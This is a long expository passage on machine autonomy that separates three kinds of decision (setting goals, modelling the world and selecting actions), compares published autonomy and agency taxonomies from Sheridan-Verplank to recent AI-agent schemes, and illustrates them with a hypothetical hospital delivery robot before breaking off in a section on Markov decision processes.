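# Dimensions of autonomy in machines: setting goals, modelling the world and selecting actions

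## What does it mean for a machine to decide something for itself?

A machine is autonomous about a decision when it makes that decision without a person approving it. People apply the word "autonomous" to robot vacuum cleaners, driverless cars, weapons and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs, usually built on large language models, that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. These machines make very different decisions. A robot vacuum cleaner picks its path across the floor, but a person decided that the floor should be clean. Most decisions these machines make are about which goal to pursue, which model of the world to rely on, or which action to take.

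An *agent* is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. An *action* is anything the agent does that can change those surroundings, such as turning a wheel or sending an email. A *goal* is either a state that the agent's actions serve to bring about, such as a parcel being on the ward, or a measure over outcomes that they serve to increase, such as how quickly the parcel arrives. The agent's *world model* is whatever it uses to predict the state of its surroundings and the results of its actions. It might be a detailed simulation or a single number. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent may be in. For example, a self-driving car's policy might include "stop if the light is red".

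Researchers have never agreed on how much a system must do to count as an agent, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus. After reviewing about ten definitions in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser proposed a broad one, that an autonomous agent senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affects what it will sense later. A thermostat meets this definition, but a payroll program does not, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and stops. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires much more, including some capacity to weigh what matters in the current situation, which excludes the thermostat. The disagreement matters little here, because the notion of an agent is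 a tool for analysing systems, as Russell and Norvig's AI textbook remarks in a passage Franklin and Graesser quote. The broad definition is more useful for this purpose because it includes a device simple enough to analyse completely.

### Automation and autonomy

An ordinary toaster is automatic because it heats for a set time and then stops without anyone having to stand over it. But *Autonomy Reconsidered* (Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, 2021) points out that it gives every kind of bread the same time, including the kinds that burn easily. A toaster that senses how brown the bread is and stops at the right shade responds to the state of the world. The paper describes a common view that autonomy starts with this kind of response.

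The thermostat is harder to classify. Goodrich and colleagues give the whole algorithm for one that controls only an air conditioner: if the temperature is at or above the desired value, turn the air conditioner on; otherwise turn it off. This thermostat has no memory, but it responds to its surroundings. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, nevertheless classes the thermostat as automated and not autonomous, because it runs an explicit controller for a fixed set of goals and its temperature readings need no interpretation. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, reports that people tend to call an old mechanical thermostat "automatic", a programmable one "automated" and a learning one "autonomous", with no clear boundaries between the words.

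A machine decides something for itself when it works out the response at the time, rather than using one its designer worked out beforehand. A single machine can therefore make some decisions for itself and not others. This view draws on *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016), which defines automation as following a fixed set of rules, and autonomy as achieving a given goal in conditions where nobody could have written a rule for every case. Another popular distinction, which appears in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023), is that an automatic system does exactly as programmed while an autonomous one can make choices. Taken literally, this doesn't work, because a driverless car also does what it is programmed to do.

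### Autonomous about what?

A self-driving car decides when to brake, when to change lanes and how to get around a parked van, but its passenger decides where to go. Scharre uses this example to argue that the word "autonomous" is meaningless until one names the task, and he seems clearly right, since the car is autonomous about manoeuvres but not about destinations.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the "levels" of driving automation, separates driving from deciding where to go. Its "dynamic driving task" includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing destinations and waypoints. The standard also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems "obey the commands of users".

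Official definitions of autonomy contradict one another mostly because they concern different decisions. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an ISO/IEC international standard, defines autonomy largely in terms of setting goals. It calls a system autonomous if it can modify its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention. The glossary entry *Autonomous systems*, from the German research institute bidt, gives this definition alongside two others, which are about pursuing goals. Under the definition from acatech, the German academy of engineering, an autonomous system achieves a *predetermined* goal without human control or detailed programming. Under the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a human operator or another system assigns the goals. An ordinary robotaxi is autonomous by acatech's definition but not by ISO/IEC's.

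The dividing line can also move. SAE International notes that in a ride-hailing or delivery fleet, software may even choose the destinations, based on purposes that a dispatcher defines. The destination then becomes a *subgoal*, a goal that the system adopts as a means to another goal, such as serving the waiting customers. A person still supplies that other goal.

Most current AI agents are in much the same position as the car. Ferreira observes that an outside event, such as a request or a schedule, typically triggers them, and they can then carry out long and sophisticated sequences of steps. A coding agent may choose the order in which it rewrites forty files without having decided whether the program needed rewriting.

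Autonomy in this sense is separate from power. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and gives the example of an agent that can only call a calculator. If that agent runs all day in the background without supervision, it has a great deal of autonomy but can accomplish very little. Conversely, a brilliant planner that must wait for a person to approve each step is not autonomous about those steps.

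### The decision formula

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a standard formula that shows where goals, models and actions each come in. Write *u* for the objective, a function that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. Write *M* for the world model, which gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. Write π for a policy, and Π for the set of policies open to the agent. The formula is:

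π* = argmax over π in Π of E_M[ *u* | π ]

In words: choose the policy with the highest expected value of the objective *u* under the model *M*. The expected value is an average over outcomes, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

E_M[ *u* | π ] = sum over outcomes *o* of P_M(*o* | π) × *u*(*o*)

These lines don't specify where the objective, the model and the policy come from. Either a person or the machine has to supply each one, and in that sense there are three kinds of decision.

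Goodrich and colleagues reach the same list by a different argument. Their paper is mainly about measuring autonomy, but they write in a short passage on self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, that a self-directed agent needs algorithms to select goals, process knowledge and select actions. They draw this from the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that an idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure. The thesis seems to show only that a machine that does these things must do them by algorithm, and doesn't explain why there should be three of them. The list is better supported by an idea they take up shortly afterwards from the AI pioneer Allen Newell, that a rational agent uses the knowledge available to it to pursue a course of action compatible with its goals. Goals, knowledge and action are older names for *u*, *M* and π. The robotics paper *Autonomics* (2019)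 similarly has separate functions for updating a model of the environment, choosing among goals and computing a plan.

Once *u*, *M* and Π are in place, the formula determines the best policy (ties aside). The policy is still not redundant, because in practice nearly everything is left to decide. The rules of chess and the aim of winning determine the best moves in principle, but a chess program still has to search for them. Sifakis notes that nobody can write out an explicit controller in advance for large or complex environments, so machines plan a limited number of steps ahead and use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. Two chess programs with the same goal and the same rules can play quite differently.

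Conversely, a designer can give a machine a policy but no explicit *u* or *M*. Teaching slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, describe the policy as sufficient on its own to determine behaviour. In the same slides, the reward signal defines the goal. Course notes from StFX, a Canadian university, list the model of the environment as optional. The thermostat is this kind of machine. Its rule does not state that air conditioners cool rooms. The engineer knew this and what the occupants wanted, and used both to write the one-line rule before the device left the factory.

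### A hospital robot

Take an imaginary robot that carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. It has two routes. Route A takes 4 minutes if the corridor is clear and 14 if something blocks it. Route B always takes 8. Let *p* be the probability that route A is blocked. The average time by route A is then

4 × (1 − *p*) + 14 × *p* = 4 + 10*p* minutes.

If the goal is to minimize the average delivery time, the robot should take route A whenever 4 + 10*p* is less than 8, or *p* is below 0.4. It takes A when *p* = 0.3, because A then averages 7 minutes, and B when *p* = 0.6, because A would average 10. In the formula, *u* is the negative of the delivery time in minutes, *M* consists of *p* and the travel times, and Π contains only A and B.

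The robot had the same goal and the same two routes in both cases. Only its model of the corridor changed, so it took a different route.

Suppose that *p* stays at 0.3 but the goal changes. If route A runs past the patients' bedrooms and route B does not, a robot whose goal is to disturb as few patients as possible takes B, although A is still faster on average and the robot's estimate of *p* hasn't moved. A much smaller change of goal can also change the choice. If the goal is to maximise the chance of delivering the medicine within 10 minutes, B is better, because it always meets the deadline and A meets it only when the corridor is clear, 70 per cent of the time. If the deadline is 5 minutes, A is better, even at *p* = 0.6, because B can never meet it. Minimising the average time, meeting the 10-minute deadline and meeting the 5-minute deadline are all reasonable readings of "deliver the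 medicine quickly", so whoever turns that phrase into a *u* is choosing between them, possibly without noticing.

### Grades and profiles

For each of the three, it helps to have a rough way to record how much of the decision the machine makes. Three grades will do:

- **Fixed**: someone settled the matter in advance, and the machine works with what it has.
- **Chosen from a given set**: someone supplied the options, and the machine picks among them.
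- **Constructed**: the machine produces an option that nobody had listed for it.

A system's *autonomy profile* is its three grades, one each for goals, world model and actions. The grades and profiles are only an aid to explanation. They are not taken from any standard, and nobody has validated them as a measurement. The middle grade covers everything from a choice between two corridors to a choice among billions of parameter settings.

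The thermostat is graded "fixed" on all three dimensions. A person sets its goal by turning the dial. Its model of the world is the engineer's understanding of air conditioners, built into the wiring. Its action selection is also fixed, even though it switches between on and off, because the rule that determines when it switches was complete before anyone installed the device.

The robot's profile depends on details that the story has so far left open.

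| System | Goals | World model | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Robot, with *p* typed in by staff | fixed | fixed | chosen from a given set |
| Robot that estimates *p* from its own trips | fixed | chosen from a given set | chosen from a given set |

In the last row, the robot keeps a tally. If it met a blockage on 3 of its last 10 trips along route A, it might set *p* to 0.3. Its options are all the numbers between 0 and 1, and a designer supplied both that set and the assumption that a single number is enough to describe the corridor. A robot would have constructed something if it had discovered for itself that blockages cluster around mealtimes and added the time of day to its model, or if it had worked out a third route from a floor plan.

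The grade for actions depends on what happens inside the machine. Suppose an engineer does the arithmetic above and installs the rule "take A if *p* is below 0.4, otherwise take B". While the route times stay the same, that robot drives exactly like one that compares the two routes itself, but its grade for actions is "fixed", like the thermostat's. If building work lengthens route B to 9 minutes and both robots receive the new figure, the one that compares routes will switch at *p* = 0.5, while the other will keep switching at 0.4 until somebody rewrites the rule.

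## How have autonomous systems been classified?

Engineers have been ranking machines by autonomy since at least 1978, and philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers have since added other schemes. The schemes rarely match because they use different criteria, such as how much a person still does or how sophisticated the machine is. Hardly any of them treat setting goals, modelling the world and selecting actions as separate dimensions.

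### Single ladders

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale, which has ten levels of automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, where they also reviewed how operators remotely control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the levels in the form most writers now use.

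At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up it acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person. The hospital robot at level 4 would recommend route A and wait for somebody to send it. At level 6 it would announce route A, wait perhaps ten seconds and set off.

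All ten levels concern the same decision, which action to take. They assume that someone has already set the task, and they don't cover how the computer gets its picture of the situation. If autonomy means deciding without a person's approval, the machine is already fully autonomous at level 7. Levels 8 to 10 only reduce what the person is told afterwards, which matters a great deal for oversight but doesn't add autonomy in this sense.

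SAE International's levels of driving automation run from 0 to 5, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise them in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 the driver has a single automated aid. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, with the driver ready to take over. At level 4 the car needs no driver within its set conditions, and at level 5 it needs no driver anywhere. A robotaxi that works only in part of one city is therefore at level 4, however well it drives.

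The world model enters this scale at level 3, where, as Sifakis summarises it, the car takes over the monitoring of its surroundings. In 2021, SAE International marked the same division in its terminology. According to Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* (2021), it began to call levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and kept "automated driving systems" for levels 3 to 5. A single number therefore records both who monitors the road, which changes between levels 2 and 3, and where the car can drive, which is all that changes between levels 4 and 5. No level covers setting goals, since the standard leaves the choice of destination out of the driving task.

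### A ladder for each function

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. This mattered to them because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator new work in coordinating with the machine. They therefore replaced the single scale for a whole system with separate scales for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic.

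Suppose the hospital robot detects blockages with its own camera, estimates the probability *p* from its own trips, proposes a route, waits for the pharmacist to approve it and then follows it. It is highly automated at everything except selecting the action. A second robot also proposes a route and waits for approval, but the staff type in *p*. Sheridan and Verplank's ladder puts both robots at level 5. They differ on the four scales because a person does the second robot's analysis.

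Acquiring and analysing information both belong to the world model, and selecting and carrying out a decision both belong to action, which leaves no category for goals. Telecommunications engineers have since added one that comes close, called intent, which is roughly what the operator wants the network to achieve. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) reports that the levels for self-managing networks from the mobile standards body 3GPP and the industry association TM Forum grade intent separately from execution, analysis and decision. Humans keep control of intent longest. Of all the engineering scales, this one comes closest to separating goals, world model and actions.

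### Freedom from other agents

A scale that measures human involvement works less well for a system of many software agents that give one another tasks. Barber and Martin, in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, point out that the human user there may be far removed from what any one agent does. An agent could be free of human control and still take all its orders from another agent.

Researchers on multi-agent systems looked for a definition of autonomy that covered control by anyone. Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) was an influential attempt. Castelfranchi held that others can give an autonomous agent a new goal only by changing its beliefs so that it comes to see the goal as worth adopting. Barber and Martin place this paper among the works that treat autonomy as self-motivation and self-control, along with Luck and d'Inverno's,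 which defines autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems* (Carabelea, Boissier and Florea, 2004) classified the kinds of autonomy in the literature and reported that the field still had no agreed definition.

Barber and Martin modify Castelfranchi's argument into a list of three ways to intervene in an agent: change its environment, influence its beliefs, or take part in deciding its goals. Suppose the hospital robot is about to take route A. Someone who wants it to take route B can lock a door on route A, tell the robot falsely that something is probably blocking route A, or instruct it to disturb as few patients as possible. In the decision formula, the locked door changes the available policies Π, the false report changes the model *M*, and the instruction changes the objective *u*.

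In practice, one intervention can have several effects. An order to deliver a parcel gives the robot a goal, but also a new belief, that somebody wants the parcel delivered, and the message itself is a small change in the robot's environment. Barber and Martin suggest classifying each intervention by its main effect, which makes the order an intervention in goals. Unlike Castelfranchi, they hold that an agent with authority over another, as an employer has over an employee, can assign it a goal without having to convince it.

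They then define autonomy by only one of the three interventions. An agent is autonomous with respect to a goal to the degree that other agents do not intervene in decisions about how to pursue it. Their thermostat is autonomous about keeping the room within a temperature range, but not about its set point, the temperature it aims for. In their view, people who disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous are disagreeing about which of these goals matters more.

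Barber and Martin's "goals" include subgoals, tasks and intentions, so their measure doesn't distinguish choosing a subgoal from choosing what to do about it. It also ignores influence on an agent's beliefs. If a neighbouring robot feeds the hospital robot false values of *p* all day, the hospital robot still scores as highly autonomous, although the neighbour is effectively choosing its route. That seems to me too literal a reading of "free from intervention", and it results from leaving the world model out of the measure.

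### Independent dimensions

Scharre also rejects a single scale of autonomy, and he and Horowitz explain the alternative more fully in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). They observe that different writers' levels of autonomy rarely match, and that a report by the US Defense Science Board had rejected levels altogether. They propose three dimensions instead.

One way to classify autonomous systems is by the relation between human and machine. A semi-autonomous machine has a human "in the loop", which means it stops and waits for human input. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that have an on-the-loop mode, for attacks that arrive too quickly for a person to respond to each.

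Another dimension is the complexity of the machine, from a trip wire to a robot that has taught itself to walk. The third is the type of decision the machine makes. For weapons, Scharre and Horowitz list tasks such as identifying potential targets, selecting which ones to engage, timing the shot and homing in. Identifying a target uses the weapon's world model, selecting one gives it a subgoal, and homing in is action. Scharre and Horowitz don't group the tasks this way, but their list is open-ended and can include all three kinds of decision.

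They call the dimensions independent because a machine's place on one does not determine its place on the others. A thermostat runs without supervision while its owner is out, yet it is simple and decides very little. Making a machine's reasoning more sophisticated doesn't by itself give it control of more tasks. The task can also differ while supervision and sophistication stay the same, as with Scharre's examples of a mine and a toaster.

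Sartor and Omicini (2016), in *The Autonomy of Technological Systems and Responsibilities for their Use*, choose different dimensions: independence, cognitive skills and cognitive architecture. Architecture includes how far the system adapts and how it is directed towards goals (its teleology). They call the dimensions "orthogonal" because, much as Scharre argues, one system can score very differently on each. A superb chess program that only suggests moves to a human player has great skill but little independence, while a thermostat has great independence but little skill.

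These arguments show that the combinations are possible, but the dimensions are probably still related in practice, since engineers have good reason to supervise a machine more closely when its task is dangerous. Sartor and Omicini's scheme includes goals under teleology, but it has no separate dimension for the world model or the choice of action.

### Sifakis's five functions

Sifakis defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to achieve a set of goals by its own means, adapting to changes in its environment. He divides the work this requires into perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation.

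One of his examples is a soccer-playing robot. Perception turns camera images into the position and speed of the ball and each player. Reflection uses these to update a model of the game, in which only the state of play changes because the field and the rules are fixed. Goal management picks the goals that best suit the situation, such as defending or attacking. Planning then works out moves to achieve them in real time, using stored patterns of play. Self-adaptation supervises the other functions. If the opponents were faster than expected, it might revise the estimate of their speed and, as a result, the choice between attack and defence.

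Four of the functions correspond to the three decisions. Perception and reflection supply the world model, goal management chooses goals, and planning selects actions. Self-adaptation doesn't belong to any one decision, because it can change how the machine makes these decisions.

In goal management, the agent picks from a list of goals that the designer stores in its "knowledge repository", so the grade for goals is "chosen from a given set". Self-adaptation can add or remove a goal after an exceptional event, or when another agent requires it. But Sifakis describes the creation and handling of goals as a "grand challenge", and he counts matching the human capacity to create new goals among the barriers that machines have yet to overcome.

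He also calls the five functions orthogonal, meaning that either a person or the machine may be responsible for each one, independently of who performs the others. A system is fully autonomous when the machine performs all five. The functions still rely on one another, since the planner needs the model that reflection builds. The scheme also implies a *partial order*, a ranking in which some pairs cannot be compared. For example, a robot that perceives for itself but leaves planning to a person ranks neither above nor below a robot with the same goals that plans for itself but leaves perception to a person.

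Sifakis equates full autonomy with SAE level 5. This can be right only if "goal management" means decisions such as when to overtake, because a passenger in a level 5 car still chooses the destination.

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) reorganises the scheme into three modules around a shared knowledge base. The perception module interprets incoming data. The reactive module predicts how the situation could develop, identifies the relevant goals and makes a plan, so prediction and action selection now happen in the same module. The proactive module, the main novelty, monitors the machine's own condition and generates goals to keep it working.

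When a self-driving car's battery falls below 15 per cent, for instance, the proactive module produces candidate goals without a passenger's request: recharge at station A, recharge at station B, or return to base. It checks which are feasible, compares them by cost and applicable rules, and passes the best one to the reactive module. In another of Sifakis's examples, a car with a map several years old generates the goal of updating it, which is a goal about its own world model.

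The car sets its own goals only in a modest sense, because recharging is a subgoal of its mission to carry passengers, which a person supplied. Sifakis allows the candidate goals to come from a stored list, from rules or from machine learning. If they come from a stored list, the car's grade for goals is no higher than the soccer robot's. The grade would rise to "constructed" only if rules or learning produced a candidate that nobody had listed.

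Sifakis compares his new architecture with the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, a long-established way of building agents. BDI separates what an agent believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing, which nearly matches the division into world model, goals and actions. He objects that many BDI systems select from a library of ready-made plans, whereas his architecture builds plans as situations arise. He wants to move action selection from the grade "chosen from a given set" to the grade "constructed".

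### Two official definitions

ISO/IEC's terminology standard reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goal or domain of use. It defines a system as "automated" if it merely functions without human intervention under specified conditions, and as "heteronomous" if it operates under outside intervention, control or oversight. Philosophers use "heteronomous" to mean governed by others.

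By this standard, the hospital robot is automated even if it runs all night unsupervised. It would become autonomous if it could, on its own, start carrying post in the office building next door or give up deliveries to guard the pharmacy. How it models the corridor and picks a route does not affect this classification.

This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the standard's definition of an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives". A system that replaced its objective would seem to no longer meet that definition, unless the new objective still served some broader human one. The bidt glossary raises a similar question about how a system's "own" goal could relate to people's reasons for building it.

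The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses the word "autonomy" much more broadly. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and its recitals explain autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, but the system doesn't have to choose them.

A note in the ISO/IEC standard has almost the same phrase, but in it AI systems operate with "varying levels of *automation*". The Act's "autonomy" is therefore close to ISO/IEC's "automation", and a robot could have autonomy in the Act's sense without being autonomous in ISO/IEC's sense.

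### Schemes for AI agents

Language models gave people a new reason to ask which programs are agents, and the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the answer comes in several degrees at once. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives each system a profile on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness**: whether it seeks out certain states and keeps to them when something disturbs it.
- **Autonomy**: whether it can start acting by itself and, at a higher level, how much it learns instead of relying on built-in knowledge.
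- **Efficacy**: whether it can affect the world without someone else's help.
- **Planning**: how far ahead it can link its decisions together.
- **Intentionality**: whether it acts for reasons, which in Dung's account involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on them.

Comparing the profiles of two systems does not always show which is more of an agent overall. Dung counts this as an advantage, because one system may be more of an agent than the other in some respects and less in others.

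Dung gives ChatGPT as an example of a system without even minimal autonomy, since it does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. A cat has a high level of autonomy because it learns about its surroundings and acquires new preferences during its life. The autonomy dimension combines learning a world model with developing new goals, but a machine could do one without the other. For example, a robot might learn the layout of a hospital but never acquire a goal beyond delivering medicines.

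Goal-directedness is closer to the decision formula. At the high end, Dung requires a system to represent how valuable outcomes are (*u*) separately from how its actions lead to them (*M*), and to calculate the best action from both. A system at the lower end has only learned which actions tend to work in which situations, which is nearer to having a policy alone.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions to draw up "agentic profiles" of systems such as the Go program AlphaGo and a Waymo driverless car. The dimensions include generality, efficacy and autonomy, which has six levels adapted from SAE's. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change and on whether its environment is simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the system affects the world only through people. An agent with limited powers in the physical world gets the same efficacy score, E.3, as one with comprehensive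 control of a simulation.

The fourth dimension is goal complexity, which runs from having no goal, through pursuing a single goal directly, to breaking a hard goal into many subgoals and balancing them. At the top level, GC.5, the agent can also generate its own goals without limit. The scale therefore combines handling complicated goals with choosing goals, which are different abilities. Handling a complicated goal mostly requires planning, and an agent can plan very well without ever choosing what to pursue. A toy car that drives to random spots it picks on the floor generates its own targets but needs no subgoals, so it fits no level of the scale. The world model also has no dimension of its own, and perception is included only as part of efficacy.

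In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang return to a single scale, with levels defined by what the user does. They illustrate each level with an agent that has the same model, tools and computer and gets the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
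| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on demand, for example by summarising a report. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share out the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent comes back only when something blocks it or needs approval, such as a login. |
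| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report, and the user's only control is an emergency off-switch. |

The request is the same at every level, so the user always sets the goal. The levels differ in who controls the subgoals and actions. At level 5 the agent devises its own research questions, but only to answer the user's question. The levels are defined without reference to the agent's world model.

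Feng and colleagues maintain that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, and their example makes a good case for this. The test they propose for measuring autonomy doesn't separate the two as well. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, and the agent is rated level 5 if it reaches a set score on the tasks. Otherwise the user becomes more involved in each round until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. But an agent may need help either because its designers made it consult people or because it isn't good enough to finish alone. A weak agent that never consults anybody would get a low autonomy level because it lacks skill, even though it has plenty of autonomy.

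### Schemes from 2026

Several schemes from 2026 build on these. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels unchanged. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts them and adds five levels of "agency", which measure how far an agent's actions reach. It points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. For example, a person's approval does not make a sent email reversible.

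Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collect tests for five dimensions of "agenticness": environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (consistency in memory, context and intent over time). They treat learning as a separate dimension, whereas Dung includes it in autonomy. They still put forming a goal and achieving one in the same dimension.

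The most substantial revision, *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), distinguishes what an agent can do from what its owner lets it do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues wrote it for use at ExxonMobil. They criticise Feng and colleagues for giving no procedure to assess an agent's capability or the consequences of its mistakes. In their scheme, an assessor first gives the agent a capability level from C1 to C5, which limits how much permission it can have. The company then picks a permission level from A1 to A5, based on the risk, whether it can reverse the agent's actions and who will answer for them. An agent capable of running a whole workflow may still have permission only to give advice.

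The permission levels are unusual because they take account of who sets the goals. At A1 a person calls on the agent for each task, at A2 the agent only advises, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 people set the goals and constraints but no longer watch each step. At A5 they set only "policies", meaning organisational rules and limits, not the π of the decision formula. Moving from A4 to A5 therefore seems to give the agent some choice of goals, within limits people have authorised. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

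### The schemes side by side

The older engineering scales mostly leave out goals because they start from a task somebody has already assigned. The schemes for AI agents usually address goals, but several leave out the world model. In the table, "left out" means a scheme has no level, function or dimension for that decision.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Goals | World model | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
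| Sheridan and Verplank | who selects the action, and what the person hears about it | left out | left out | all ten levels |
| SAE International | who drives, who monitors the road, and where | left out | monitoring, from level 3 | steering, speed, manoeuvres |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | automation of four functions | left out | acquiring and analysing information | selecting and carrying out |
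| Telecom network levels | automation of four kinds of task | intent | analysis | decision and execution |
| Castelfranchi | self-motivation and self-control | the agent's own goals | beliefs, as the way to influence goals | left out |
| Barber and Martin | freedom from others in pursuing a goal | subgoals only | listed, but left out of the measure | merged with subgoals |
| Scharre and Horowitz | human control, complexity, type of decision | not named, but possible as a type of decision | the same | the same |
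| Sartor and Omicini | independence, cognitive skills, architecture | teleology | left out as a separate item | left out as a separate item |
| Sifakis, 2018 | who performs five functions | goal management | perception and reflection | planning |
| Sifakis, 2026 | three modules | proactive and reactive modules | perception and reactive modules | reactive module |
| ISO/IEC | ability to change one's own goal or domain of use | the whole definition, with domain of use | left out | left out |
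| EU AI Act | degree of independence from people | left out: objectives need not be the system's own | left out of "autonomy" | independence of action |
| Dung | five dimensions of agency | goal-directedness; new goals under autonomy | learning, under autonomy | planning and efficacy |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | goal complexity | left out | autonomy and efficacy |
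| Feng and colleagues | the user's role | subgoals only | left out | planning and execution |
| *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* | human oversight, and reach of actions | left out | left out | both scales |
| Lassiter and Bent | five dimensions of agenticness | goal-directed behaviour | environmental interaction and learning | environmental interaction and autonomy |
| Zheng and colleagues | permission and capability | people set goals at A4, only policies at A5 | perception and reasoning, in capability only | all permission levels |

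## What does a machine decide when it selects actions?

Once a person has given a machine a goal and a model of the world, the machine still has to work out what to do. In the decision formula, *u* and *M* are given, and the machine still needs the policy, π. It can follow a rule an engineer wrote, search for a plan, or use a policy it learned by trial and error. Real machines often combine these methods.

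### Following a rule

A condition-action rule pairs a situation with a response. Sifakis describes the controller of a heating thermostat as an automaton with two modes. It switches the heater on when the room cools to a minimum temperature and off when the room reaches a maximum. If the limits are 19 and 21 degrees, then at 20 degrees the heater stays in its current mode. The controller therefore needs one bit of memory, which keeps the heater from constantly switching on and off.

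An engineer can write this controller because a thermostat has to handle so few situations. Suppose the hospital robot had to respond to 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the lift works and whether the floor is wet. A complete table of responses would need 2²⁰ rows, just over a million. Engineers avoid writing such a table by using rules that ignore most of the facts, but the robot then chooses a bad action when one of the ignored facts matters.

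### Searching for a plan

A machine that plans uses its world model to try out actions before taking them. Sifakis represents the environment as a set of states joined by controllable actions, which the agent triggers, and uncontrollable actions, which are changes the environment makes by itself. The goal is to reach one state, Target, and avoid another, Bad. A good plan must achieve this whatever the environment does.

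Suppose that the hospital robot's Target is the ward, and that Bad is being trapped behind a fire door with the medicines.

| Where the robot is | What it can do | What the environment may do |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | enter the corridor or the lift | nothing |
| Corridor | go on to the ward | close a fire door and trap the robot |
| Lift | get out at the ward | send the lift to the basement |
| Basement | take the ramp to the ward | nothing |

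The planner can work backwards from the ward. The basement is safe because the ramp leads from there to the ward. The lift is safe too, since the robot ends up either at the ward or in the basement. The corridor isn't safe, because the environment can turn it into Bad before the robot gets out. That leaves the pharmacy, the lift, the basement and the ward. The environment can't push the robot out of this group of states, and the robot can always get to Target from within it. Sifakis's method is to find such a group.

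The resulting plan is a policy with a branch. The machine takes the lift and gets out at the ward, but if somebody sends the lift to the basement, it uses the ramp.

This type of planning ignores probabilities. If the fire door closes on one trip in ten thousand, the method still rules out the corridor, even if it would save five minutes on every other trip. This is sensible when Bad means running somebody over, but probably too strict when it means a late delivery.

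Sifakis notes that when the environment has a finite number of states, an algorithm can compute a "maximal controller", which contains every plan that meets the goals. If the hospital had two equally safe lifts, the controller would include plans using either one, and the goals would not determine which the robot should use. In infinite or very complex environments, there is no guarantee that a plan exists. Looking a few steps ahead may be enough for a simple safety goal, such as staying out of harmful states.

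### Markov decision processes

Often a machine also has to compare acceptable outcomes, such as arriving in 8 minutes or in 10, and allow for how likely each one is. The standard framework for this is the *Markov decision process*. It has four parts:

- **States**: the situations the agent may be in, such as standing at a particular junction.
- **Actions**: what the agent can do in each state.
- **Transition probabilities**: P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.
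- **Rewards**: R(*s*, *a*, *s′*), a number for how good that step is.

"Markov" means the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. If a corridor that was blocked ten minutes ago is probably still blocked, the designer has to include the earlier blockage in the state.

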